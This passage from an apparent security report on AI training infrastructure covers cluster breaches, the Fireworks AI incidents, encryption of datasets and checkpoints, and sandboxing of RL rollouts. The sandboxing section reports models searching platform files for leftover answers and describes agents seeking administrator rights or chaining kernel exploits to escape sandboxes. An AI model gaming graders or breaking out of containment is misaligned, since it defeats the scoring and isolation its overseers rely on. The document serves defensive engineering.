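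Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0*, published in November 2025, describes a second campaign. This time the attackers used hijacked clusters to find and infect others, and kept processor use to about 60% so that owners would be less likely to notice. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first report. Not all of these servers were necessarily compromised, and Oligo sells protection against such attacks, but the growth suggests that many users were not following the documentation. Ray 2.52, released in late 2025, added a login token, which users had to turn on themselves.

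Keeping the job service off the public internet would have stopped the outside attackers in both campaigns. For this, Google Cloud recommends private nodes, machines that by default exchange no traffic with the internet. It also recommends denying traffic between programs inside the cluster unless an application needs it. Without that rule, an intruder who gets into one notebook could submit a Ray job from inside the cluster.

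### The Fireworks AI breaches

A developer can secure its own storage and clusters and still lose data through a company it has given access to. Fireworks AI, which trains and runs open models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026.

On 6 October Fireworks found that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first bulletin, the company said the intruder had reached environment variables in evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). These variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts, included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

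A month later Fireworks had such evidence. It had brought in Unit 42, an investigation team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, and on 9 November it reported that the intruder had also reached account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, the losses included "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Customers who had relied on the first bulletin would have replaced their keys and assumed that their training data was safe.

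The later breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The next day the intruder used that provider to reach the machines and run an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

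Fireworks detected the 24 October intrusion the same day. By mid-November it had not said how the intruder first obtained the company's internal credentials, so outsiders cannot tell how long the intruder held them before 6 October. Fireworks linked the activity to a financially motivated group that steals access to language models and resells it, a practice called LLMjacking. Google's incident responders have seen LLMjacking run up more than $100,000 in charges for a victim in one day. If resale was the aim, the thieves mainly wanted keys, and the datasets may have been incidental.

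Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced an incident to Fireworks, although David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. Uber had built a cloud storage environment for Fireworks to use. On 7 October someone opened it with the provider's valid credentials and took names, addresses, dates of birth and images of driving licences without triggering Uber's alerts. The theft affected 149,346 people, according to Lilly (2026) in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*.

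By then Fireworks had known about the misuse of its credentials for a day. It told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). Fireworks might have prevented the theft if, on 6 October, it had warned every customer that had given it access, since Uber could have closed the environment from its own side.

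The damage spread furthest at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how an attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy data from a read-only bucket. The bucket held traces (records of what Cursor's coding agent had done for users) that Cursor was allowed to use for training. A few traces contained credentials that nobody had removed, which is a risk with this kind of data because coding agents read configuration files and the output of commands. The attacker used those credentials to get into online services that Cursor used, and from there reached archived source code, support emails and more credentials.

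On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to put a malicious copy of Claude Code, an Anthropic coding extension, into the cache from which Cursor's users download extensions. The copy was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Making the bucket read-only had kept the attacker from changing the traces, but not from using the keys in them to change something else. Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had credentials in the exposed traces, so even a thorough clean-up might not have prevented the attack if it missed a few keys.

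Notion, which makes workplace software, had used Fireworks to classify chats for a feature that showed customers how they were using AI. Notion says in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that Fireworks told it on 2 November about stolen data that turned out to be synthetic test material. Four days later, Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the final dataset, which included chat transcripts. The incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them.

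According to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep none of Notion's data, but Notion discovered during its investigation that Fireworks had retained some. This seems to conflict with Fireworks' own bulletin, which, as summarised in 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), says that the company's inference service retains nothing by default and that there is no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs. Both accounts could be true if Notion's classification jobs ran through a service with a different default. Customers can seldom check whether a provider has kept a promise to delete their data, so they can be sure it will not lose data only if they never send it.

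After the breaches, Fireworks revoked and replaced credentials, removed excess privileges, isolated affected systems and restricted access to storage. It also temporarily switched off self-service uploads and downloads of training datasets, and moved training jobs in its Fireworks Lab product to an environment with extra network and storage protection.

A network restriction would probably have been the best control for the keys that customers had issued to Fireworks. If a bucket accepts a provider's key only from the provider's own addresses, a thief cannot use the key from elsewhere. Cursor has since added such restrictions where its providers allow them. They would have helped less on 24 October, when the intruder was running a workload on Fireworks' machines. Keeping customer data out of reach of development machines would have helped more in that case.

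Fireworks was one of many victims that month. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counts at least nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October and three more in the first days of November.

### Managing secrets

A secret manager is a service that stores keys and passwords outside the code. A job proves its workload identity and requests a secret by name. The manager records the request, checks whether the job is allowed to have the secret and, if so, returns it. The code contains only the secret's name, so an administrator can replace the secret in one place. After a theft, the manager's log shows which jobs had fetched the secret. But the manager cannot protect a secret once a job has it. For example, a program that prints its environment variables when it crashes may copy the secret into its own log.

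In the first half of 2026, criminal groups were using credentials that others had stolen months earlier, according to Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights*. Compromised software packages had collected some of these credentials from developers. If an organisation replaces a key every T days and a thief takes it at a random moment, the thief can use it for T/2 days on average. That is six months for a key replaced yearly, 45 days for one replaced every 90 days, and half an hour for a credential that lasts an hour.

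An organisation that frequently replaces its own keys can still be attacked through an outside account it trusts. Customers of Qubole, a data platform, had created roles in their own Amazon cloud accounts that trusted Qubole's account, so its software could work on their data. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how an attacker used credentials from an account associated with Qubole to take on those roles between 14 and 26 October 2026. The attacker entered several customers' environments, read stored data and collected more secrets, without first needing to steal a key from any of those customers. Customers can reduce this risk by deleting roles for services they no longer use and restricting the others to the data each service needs.

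### Checks and policies for a whole organisation

Even careful staff will make mistakes if they manage enough settings. If an organisation has 1,000 buckets and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An organisation-wide policy blocks a dangerous setting in every project, so individual projects no longer make that decision. Google Cloud offers such policies and a scanning service that reports exposed training-data buckets. A scan finds a fault only after it exists, so an attacker may find it first. Policies are more disruptive, since a laboratory that publishes datasets will need an exception to a ban on public storage.

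In the table, a private endpoint is a network address that programs can reach only from inside the organisation's own network.

| Fault | Automatic check | Preventive policy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet can read a bucket | Try to read every bucket without logging in | Deny public storage across the organisation; publish from a separate account | Staff can still share private data through signed links |
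| A signed link covers too much or lasts too long | Search code and web pages for links; report long lifetimes | Refuse links signed with the account key; require expiring, read-only tokens for one folder | A thief can copy the folder before the token expires |
| A cluster service has no login | Scan the organisation's own addresses from outside | Use private endpoints; deny internal traffic by default; require a login | An intruder may steal a valid login |
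| Code, notebooks or training data contain secrets | Run secret scanning on new code, old versions and datasets; test whether keys still work | Block code that contains a key; use a secret manager and workload identities | Scanners miss unfamiliar formats, and reviewers dismiss real findings |
| A job uses a broad default service account | List permissions that the job has not used for 90 days | Turn off automatic grants; give each type of job its own account | The job's necessary permissions may still expose valuable data |
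| An outside provider holds a key or a trusted role | List every such key and role; report use from a new address or at unusual volume | Limit each one by dataset, network address and expiry date; rehearse cutting the provider off | An intruder on the provider's own machines looks like the provider |

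## Encrypting datasets and checkpoints in storage and in transit

If the owner of a storage bucket encrypts the files and keeps the key somewhere else, a thief who copies the bucket can't read them. Ordinary cloud encryption doesn't provide this protection. Google encrypts all customer data it stores by default, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*, and this protects the data if someone steals a disk. But the storage service decrypts a file for every request it accepts, so anyone with a stolen credential or a working link, such as Microsoft's overly broad one, receives the plaintext (the data in readable form).

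A developer can close this gap by encrypting data before uploading it and requiring a separate permission to use the key. A thief then needs access to both the storage and the key.

### Envelope encryption, step by step

Suppose a developer has 60 TB of cleaned text in 60,000 files, or shards, of 1 GB each. If one key encrypts them all, anyone who obtains that key can decrypt the whole set, and replacing it means encrypting all 60 TB again. The developer can't send the shards to a key-management service for encryption, because these services are built to handle keys, and Google's accepts at most 64 KiB at a time.

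Envelope encryption uses a separate data key for each shard and a master key that encrypts the data keys. A training pipeline could apply the procedure in Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* like this:

1. The program that writes a shard generates a random 256-bit data key in its own memory and encrypts the shard with it.
2. It sends the data key over an encrypted connection to the key service, which encrypts ("wraps") it with the master key and returns the result.
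3. The program stores the encrypted shard and the wrapped key side by side, then erases the unwrapped key.
4. Later, a training job downloads both. It sends the wrapped key to the key service and proves its workload identity.
5. The service checks whether the job's role may use the master key, logs the request and returns the unwrapped data key.
6. The job decrypts the shard in memory.

The master key never leaves the service, which may store it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally without releasing them. The wrapped key can safely be stored next to the data because only the service can unwrap it, and it does so only for authorized users.

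If the job caches shards on local disks, those copies need encryption too. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, a hardware module in the machine encrypts the fast local disks automatically. The keys exist only in that module, which destroys them when the customer stops the machine, according to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2*.

The key service's log can also reveal a theft. A job that reads 60,000 shards over 60 days requests about 1,000 keys a day, while a thief copying the whole set in a day has to request all 60,000. This signal is weaker if legitimate jobs fetch all their keys at the start, which some will do so that a failure of the key service doesn't stop the run.

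Google advises replacing master keys regularly and after a suspected incident. This takes little work because the service only has to unwrap the 60,000 data keys and wrap them again under the new master key, which means processing about 2 MB of keys rather than 60 TB of data. Destroying the old master key then makes any stolen copy of the shards and wrapped keys unreadable, except for shards whose data keys the thief has already unwrapped.

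### Deleting data by destroying its key

A large dataset is hard to delete because copies remain in backups, caches and other regions. If every copy is encrypted, the owner can destroy the key instead of finding the copies.

A developer who wants to be able to delete data by destroying its encryption key has to plan for this when the data arrives. Suppose a publisher wants its articles deleted when its licence expires. If one master key covers articles from 50 publishers, destroying it deletes all of them. Deleting only this publisher's wrapped data keys isn't reliable, because a backup may hold copies that the surviving master key can still unwrap. The developer therefore needs a master key for each supplier, and has to keep the suppliers' data under separate keys even after cleaning, when mixing it would be convenient.

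Destroying the key does not remove plaintext samples that researchers saved elsewhere, or what a model has already learned from the data. It is also irreversible, so an attacker with permission to destroy keys can wipe out a dataset in seconds. It makes sense to require a second approver and a waiting period of several days.

### AES-GCM and the nonce

Google recommends AES-GCM for the data keys. AES encrypts a 128-bit block of data with a secret key. GCM, which NIST specified in Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (2007), applies AES to longer messages and detects changes to them. Combining encryption with this detection is called authenticated encryption, and Preuß Mattsson's *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* describes AES-GCM as its most widely used form.

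GCM takes a key K and a nonce, a number that must be different for every message under that key. For each plaintext block Pᵢ it encrypts the nonce together with a counter i and combines the result with the plaintext:

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(K, nonce ‖ i)

Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ, and ‖ joins two strings. GCM then computes a tag, a short check value:

tag = AES(K, nonce ‖ 1) ⊕ GHASH(H, associated data, C)

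GHASH treats the message blocks as coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at a secret point H, which depends only on the key. GCM encrypts the result using counter value 1 to produce the tag, so the counter for the data starts at 2. The reader recomputes the tag and rejects the message if it doesn't match. Somebody who changes an encrypted shard without knowing the key has almost no chance of producing the right tag. NIST is revising the standard and will drop tags shorter than 96 bits, according to its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

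If two messages use the same key and nonce, the AES output is the same for both and cancels out:

C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′

An attacker who knows P can now calculate P′. This is a realistic danger for training data, much of which is public web text that the attacker can download. The masks on the two tags also cancel, leaving a polynomial equation that the attacker can solve for a few candidate values of H. With H, the attacker can forge tags. The cryptographer Gueron warns that a repeated nonce can severely compromise secrecy and integrity.

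A training job that uses a counter for its nonces will repeat them if it crashes and restores the counter from a checkpoint. Nonces also repeat if 100 machines share a key and each starts counting from zero. Random nonces don't need a counter but may collide by chance. With 96-bit nonces, the probability of a collision among n messages is about n² / 2⁹⁷. For 60 TB encrypted in 1 MB pieces, n is 60 million and the probability is about 2 in 100 trillion. At NIST's limit of 2³² random nonces per key, it is about 1 in 8.6 billion.

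Using a new data key for every shard makes nonces much easier to manage, because they then have to be unique only within the shard. A program can use the numbers 0 to 999 as nonces for a shard's thousand pieces, provided that it generates a new key whenever it rewrites the shard.

GCM can encrypt at most about 69 GB under one nonce, so a 14 TB checkpoint must be split into more than 200 pieces. The program that saves the checkpoint should put the run's name, the training step and each piece's position in the associated data, which GCM authenticates without encrypting. Otherwise, an attacker could swap two valid pieces encrypted under the same key, and their authentication tags would still match. The tags still cannot show whether a checkpoint is the latest one or which of several key holders wrote it.

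### What it costs

The cost of decrypting text is tiny. A set of 15 trillion tokens at about 4 bytes each is 60 TB, and a job that reads it once over 60 days needs

60 TB / (60 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 12 MB/s

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that one core of a recent Intel server processor can encrypt at most about 13.9 GB/s with AES-256-GCM. The whole training job would therefore need about a thousandth of one core to decrypt its data. Even if each of 1,000 hosts read the entire dataset, each would decrypt only 12 MB/s.

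Checkpoints are larger and are written in bursts. A common training setup keeps 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 4 for each of the two running averages, or moments, of the Adam optimizer. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model therefore takes 14 TB. The table compares this with text, image and video datasets, though the image and video sizes are only illustrative.

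| Data | Amount to process | Time | Average rate | Cores at 13.9 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: 15 trillion tokens, read once | 60 TB | 60 days | 12 MB/s | 0.0008 |
| Images: 1 billion of 500 KB each, read ten times | 5 PB | 60 days | 0.96 GB/s | 0.07 |
| Video: 10 million hours at 1 GB an hour, read once | 10 PB | 60 days | 1.9 GB/s | 0.14 |
| One checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model | 14 TB | 1 minute | 233 GB/s | 17 |

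Seventeen cores is a tiny fraction of a cluster with thousands of processors, but the cluster has to spread the work across them. A single core would take 17 minutes to encrypt a checkpoint, and any accelerators waiting for it would sit idle. If 1,000 hosts each encrypt their own 14 GB, they need about a second. They can also copy the checkpoint into ordinary memory first and encrypt it while training continues. A job that saves a checkpoint every hour for 60 days writes about 20 PB, more than 300 times the size of the text dataset, so checkpoints account for most of the encryption work. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* tells developers to encrypt the sensitive data that AI applications generate as well as the data they use, and checkpoints belong in that category.

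For image datasets, key requests are a bigger problem than the cipher. In its envelope mode, Google's Tink encryption library calls the key service for every encryption or decryption, according to Google's *I want to use client-side encryption with a cloud KMS*. If each of a billion images had its own key, one worker would spend about 116 days waiting for a billion calls, assuming 10 milliseconds per call. A developer can avoid this by packing thousands of images into each shard and encrypting each shard as a whole. Key requests matter less for video because the files are larger, and decoding compressed video usually takes far more processor time than decrypting it.

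### Traffic between storage and hosts

A developer can also encrypt data at three levels as it crosses the network. Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also secures websites, encrypts a connection between two programs. IPsec encrypts internet packets between two machines, usually in the operating system, so the programs don't have to change. Link encryption such as MACsec works on the network card or switch and protects traffic over one link, so a switch between two links may handle the data in plaintext.

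TLS is the obvious choice for traffic between storage and hosts, since the cipher can easily keep up with 12 MB/s. It is useful even if the shards are already encrypted, because it also protects the job's access token, which travels over the same connection. It also lets the job check the storage service's certificate, so an impostor can't collect tokens or supply different files.

Cloud providers can use the network card to encrypt traffic between hosts. AWS does so with 256-bit authenticated encryption on many machine types, including those with Nvidia's H100 and B200 accelerators, and says that this does not reduce network performance. The machines must be in the same region and in the same or directly connected private networks, and the traffic must not pass through a device such as a load balancer. An operator could easily break one of these conditions without noticing. AWS (2025) has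 introduced a control that finds resources sending plaintext by mistake and can enforce encryption between them.

### Why fast accelerator networks often run unencrypted

Networks that carry gradients between hosts are much harder to encrypt because they use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which has no encryption or authentication of its own. Inavolu and Hasan (2026) explain in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* that this traffic bypasses TLS and the operating system's IPsec.

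Sending the traffic back through the processor for encryption would lose the benefit of bypassing it. A server with eight 400-gigabit network cards can send 400 GB/s, about 35,000 times the rate at which the whole job reads text. Encrypting that traffic would occupy 29 cores at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured, and decrypting the incoming traffic would occupy another 29. Real software is slower because it also has to handle packets. The software company Red Hat reached about 6 Gbit/s over IPsec, with one core doing most of the processing. At that rate, the server would need more than 500 cores for its outgoing traffic.

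Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026), in *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, tried encrypting RDMA traffic in a programmable switch. Between two servers with 40 Gbit/s cards, they measured 37.2 Gbit/s without encryption, but at most 1.9 Gbit/s through the encrypting switch. The switch had no encryption hardware, so every 16-byte block had to pass through it ten times. It also used a simple mode of AES that turns identical blocks into identical ciphertext, which leaves patterns visible, and it did not detect tampering. The researchers call the speed viable for production, but it is far too slow for large-scale training. The result is weak evidence of how network cards with dedicated encryption circuits would perform. Diamond, Graham and Clark, in *Securing InfiniBand Traffic with BlueField-2 Data Processing Units*, call one such card, Nvidia's BlueField-2, a promising candidate for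 encrypting this kind of traffic.

Support for encrypting RDMA traffic is growing. NVIDIA's *IPsec Full Offload* describes IPsec for RDMA over Ethernet, which works only if the network card handles all of the IPsec processing. Inavolu and Hasan propose running MACsec on a network card with its own processors, and having the Kubernetes scheduler place jobs that request both RDMA and encryption on machines that offer them. An industry consortium released version 1.0 of the Ultra Ethernet specification in June 2025, and it includes a security layer for a new form of RDMA, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC*. The older protocols will remain in use alongside it for some time.

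NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), which Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) finalized, acknowledged that encrypting internal traffic "may not be practical at this time" and suggested private networks that outside traffic cannot reach. Such a network keeps out attackers on the internet, but anyone who taps a cable or controls a switch can still read the gradients. That risk may be acceptable in a locked hall with one tenant if the developer isn't trying to defend against state attackers. On a rented cluster with other customers, it is worth paying for cards that encrypt traffic.

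Links between buildings always need encryption. Some developers now train one model across several sites, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept traffic on the long-distance connections. In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is meant to protect against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. They are unsure whether even this is enough.

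### The job still needs plaintext

Encryption in storage and in transit stops protecting a shard once the training job opens it, because ordinary training needs readable data. Asad and Grunseid note that, without special hardware, a model's weights and data sit in plaintext in the host's memory, where a privileged operator can read them. An intruder inside the job, or a researcher who chooses its code, can also read them and keep requesting decryption keys.

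The permission to unwrap keys needs the same protection as the data. It helps to separate roles so that storage administrators can't use the master key and key administrators can't read the bucket. A developer that distrusts the cloud provider can keep the master key in a hardware module of its own. This protects stored data from the provider's staff, but the unwrapped keys still enter the provider's machines whenever a job runs. Protecting the data from the provider during a job requires either a trusted execution environment, which can prove what software is running before the key service releases a key, or a method of computing on encrypted data.

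### Personal data

Encrypting data in storage and in transit does not affect what the model learns from it. If a decrypted shard contains a patient's name and diagnosis, the model may memorise them, and Guo and Tomlinson note that it is difficult to prove that it has not. To prevent memorisation of these details, the developer has to change the data before training.

Tokenization replaces a sensitive value with a random stand-in and keeps the pair in a protected lookup table. This kind of tokenization is unrelated to splitting text into tokens for a language model. Field-level encryption replaces the value with ciphertext, and removal deletes it or replaces it with a general label.

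| Method | What the model reads | Who can restore the value | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | A stand-in such as PERSON-48213 | Anyone who can read the lookup table | The table becomes a target |
| Field-level encryption | Ciphertext | Anyone who may use the key | It suits database columns better than names scattered through prose |
| Removal | A gap or a label such as NAME | Nobody, unless the original still exists | It can destroy information the model needs |

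Tokenization is useful when the model has to learn that several records concern the same person, because the same stand-in can be used in each record. Encryption can do this too if the same name always produces the same ciphertext, but anyone who sees the data can then count how often each value occurs. AES-GCM with a new nonce each time hides the repetition, but the model then can't learn anything from the ciphertext. Removal is the safest of the three for details the model doesn't need.

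All three methods depend on finding the personal data first. If a dataset contains 10 million personal details and a detector finds 99% of them, 100,000 remain. The surrounding text can also identify someone whose name has been removed, for instance by mentioning a rare disease and a small town.

Tokenization and field-level encryption help when someone later asks for their data to be deleted. A model may have memorised a stand-in value or a piece of ciphertext that the developer can't easily remove from the weights. But once the developer destroys the lookup entry or the key, along with any backups, nobody can turn what the model memorised back into a name.

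## Sandboxing training jobs and the code they run

Once a training job decrypts its data, any code inside the job can read it. Outsiders wrote some of that code and a model generated some, and the developer has usually read very little of either. A sandbox protects the machine from such code, while a trusted execution environment protects code and data from whoever runs the machine. Google Cloud therefore recommends a sandbox for agents that execute generated code, and says its confidential machines do not stop attacks on the application itself.

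### Where untrusted code comes from

Training jobs import many third-party packages, any of which may be malicious, as torchtriton was. On a shared machine, other tenants' jobs are also untrusted code.

In reinforcement learning, training jobs also run code written by the model. A program called a harness runs the code, a grader scores the result and the trainer updates the weights. Each attempt at a task is called a rollout, and there are too many rollouts for anyone to read the code before it runs. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon service that created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's larger platform, where one unit serves about 3 million sandboxes a day.

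Code can cause trouble without being malicious. Huang and colleagues report that models searched the platform's files for leftover answers, and that ordinary commands and mistakes sometimes crashed the operating system. A crash can ruin other rollouts on the same machine, and the model may then learn from the wrong scores.

The developer also cannot list in advance everything the code will need. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,833 recorded agent sessions and found that in 30.8% of them the agent imported new packages after its first turn. A sandbox must therefore either contain a great many packages or fetch them from somewhere, and fetching them opens a possible route out of the sandbox.

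### What the inner code shares with the host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs use system calls, of which Linux has more than 300, to open files, send data or start other programs through the kernel. A program that exploits a kernel bug can take over the machine and read the memory of everything else on it. Isolation layers differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the sandboxed code can reach.

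Process limits are the lightest layer. The host runs the code as an ordinary program under an account with few permissions, caps its memory and processor time, and filters out some system calls. The remaining calls go straight to the host's kernel. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool of this kind that needs no administrator rights and is designed to let an operator inspect a program's changes to files before keeping or discarding them.

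A container uses Linux namespaces to give code its own process list, file tree and network, and control groups to limit the resources it uses. The code's system calls still reach the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products in their default settings. The one built on runc, a standard program for starting containers, reported the same kernel version inside the sandbox as outside and had no system-call filter. Operators can add a filter, but they have to guess which calls an agent will need, and a strict filter can break a legitimate tool.

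gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, answers system calls itself. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements much of the Linux kernel, and a helper called the Gofer handles files. In the version that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, the Sentry could make only 84 kinds of system call to the host. An attacker has to take over the Sentry or the Gofer first, and then find a bug in the host's kernel that the compromised program can reach.

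A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The processor's virtualisation features prevent this guest kernel from controlling the host directly. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, supplies virtual disks and network cards. Firecracker, Amazon's monitor, could make 55 kinds of system call in the same tests. An attacker who controls the guest kernel still has to break through the monitor, its virtual devices or KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside microVMs.

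### Start-up times and running costs

Published container start-up times differ partly because they cover different steps. The runc program alone takes about 65 milliseconds to start a container, according to *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026). In *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, Khan (2026) found that Docker, which does more of the preparation, took 568 milliseconds on a solid-state disk and 1,157 on a hard disk. Creating the namespaces took only 8 to 10 milliseconds of that, so isolation accounts for very little of the start-up time.

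In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) timed a full container start at 0.57 seconds with Docker, 0.68 with gVisor, 1.9 with Kata and 2.4 with Firecracker. Their abstract gives a lower figure for Docker, 0.38 seconds, and both work for Edera, which makes a competing product. Firecracker can boot a bare virtual machine much faster, in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026).

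gVisor's main cost comes while the code is running. In a healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40% to sequential file reads. That hardly matters to an agent waiting for a model's reply, but it could matter a great deal to a job that reads a large dataset.

| Layer | What the inner code shares with the host | Start-up | Main running cost | Accelerator access |
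|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The kernel, plus any files and devices the rules leave open | Under 10 ms is *Sandlock*'s design goal | Very little | Host's driver |
| Container | The kernel | 65 ms for runc alone; roughly 0.4–0.6 s with Docker on a solid-state disk | Very little | Host's driver, through a toolkit |
| gVisor | The kernel, through the Sentry and Gofer | About 0.7 s | Slower file access and system calls | Host's driver, for supported GPU models |
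| MicroVM | KVM, the monitor and its virtual devices | Low hundreds of ms to boot; about 2 s for a full container start | Memory for each guest | A whole device, or a partition if hardware and driver allow |

All of these times assume that the software is already on the machine. Sivaraman and colleagues started a container whose image had to come over the network, and it took 17.4 seconds to become ready. Downloading and unpacking the task's own layer took 15.0 of them. They got much better results by saving a container's memory after it had loaded its packages, then restoring copies. Across 50 of these snapshots, the restore time was approximately

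restore time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × size in MB

so a 32 MB snapshot takes about 0.42 seconds. A snapshot must not contain a key or token, because every sandbox restored from it would receive a copy.

Start-up time matters less for long tasks. The median microVM on DeepSeek's platform lives for 15.5 minutes, so a 2.4-second start-up delay is about 0.3% of its lifetime. A small delay on every command can add more time. In a run of a million rollouts with 150 commands each, an extra second at start-up adds 278 worker-hours, while an extra 10 milliseconds per command adds 417, according to *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares containers, a hosted sandbox and full cloud virtual machines. Start-up times for a trivial command differed by a factor of up to 110, but the gap between the hosted sandbox and the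 virtual machine shrank to a factor of 1.9 on a realistic coding task. The researchers work for Daytona, a sandbox company, and the hosted sandbox had the fastest starts.

Memory use is the more serious drawback of microVMs. A sandbox mostly waits for the model, using almost no processor time but still holding its memory. Huang and colleagues have run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. At those densities, a job with 32,000 sandboxes needs 10 machines with containers and 40 with microVMs. The real difference may be smaller, because the two kinds of sandbox ran different tasks and neither figure is a hard limit. Part of the waste arises because each microVM keeps its own copy of the same files in memory. When DeepSeek let microVMs share one copy, peak memory use fell by 40.2%.

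### The argument for microVMs

Abhishek Bhardwaj, who works on reinforcement-learning and agent infrastructure at OpenAI, argued for accepting these drawbacks in a conference talk on 1 July 2026. The written version, *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), describes an agent that tries to gain administrator rights to finish its task. In a container, one kernel exploit could expose every other sandbox on the machine. With gVisor, the agent would need a chain of exploits, but models are getting better at finding and chaining bugs. In a microVM, the agent could take over its whole guest system without gaining control of the host.

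Bhardwaj accepts that escapes from microVMs remain possible, and recommends making the monitor small, writing it in a memory-safe language and confining each virtual device separately, so that a flaw in the virtual disk doesn't automatically give an attacker the network card's permissions. Bhardwaj also argues that engineers can often fix a slow system later, while a company may never regain the trust it loses in a breach.

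Compatibility is another reason to choose microVMs. Bhardwaj has repeatedly seen teams start with containers or gVisor and later discover that their agents need a complete Linux machine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running all reinforcement-learning sandboxes on gVisor at first, then moving a subset to Kata because microVMs behave more like ordinary Linux. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports using a separate microVM for every task, with more than 100,000 sandboxes over training and evaluation.

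gVisor did better than the microVMs on one test. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked whether code in each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that past exploits had used. The code reached 5 in gVisor, 7 in the Firecracker product, 11 in the runc product and 12 in Arrakis, a microVM sandbox that Bhardwaj developed before joining OpenAI, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Arrakis did badly partly because programs inside the guest could use the virtualisation interface. Code that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, and an attacker who exploits a microVM's guest kernel has still not reached the host, so the counts are better evidence that configuration matters than that gVisor is safer.

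Slow updates may be a bigger problem than the choice of isolation layer. The same study found that some products ran versions of their isolation software that were more than a year old. The self-hosted Firecracker product had not changed its default version in 399 days. An operator who chooses a microVM for its strong boundary loses much of that benefit by leaving known flaws unpatched.

Amazon's Sandman runs the model's code in ordinary containers rather than in Firecracker, Amazon's own microVM. Yan and colleagues explain that a microVM needs either a whole physical server or nested virtualisation (a virtual machine inside another one). gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that blocks their sandboxes' outbound traffic. The code therefore runs as root and shares a kernel with other jobs, and Yan and colleagues expressly do not claim protection against a malicious neighbouring job.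 That may be acceptable for a weak model on a cluster with one owner, but it is hard to justify for a model that can find kernel bugs.

DeepSeek's useful compromise is to run its containers inside larger virtual machines. Code that escapes a container reaches the guest kernel first, and must also break out of the virtual machine to reach the physical host. One escape can still affect every container in that virtual machine. A developer can limit the damage by never running different users' jobs in the same virtual machine, though this leaves some capacity unused.

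### Sharing accelerators

A sandbox may contain code that uses a GPU much less effectively than it contains ordinary code. The GPU's driver is large and runs partly in the kernel, and jobs have to send it complicated requests. Under Docker's *GPU access* instructions, users install the driver on the host and expose the GPU to the container, so a flaw in the driver can undermine the container's isolation. gVisor's *GPU Support* lists PyTorch among the many workloads it can run. gVisor forwards their requests to the host's driver, and its design document, *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), excludes any isolation between GPU jobs beyond what the driver and hardware already provide. In April 2025, gVisor supported the T4, L4, A10G, A100 and H100, according to the software directory pkg.go.dev.

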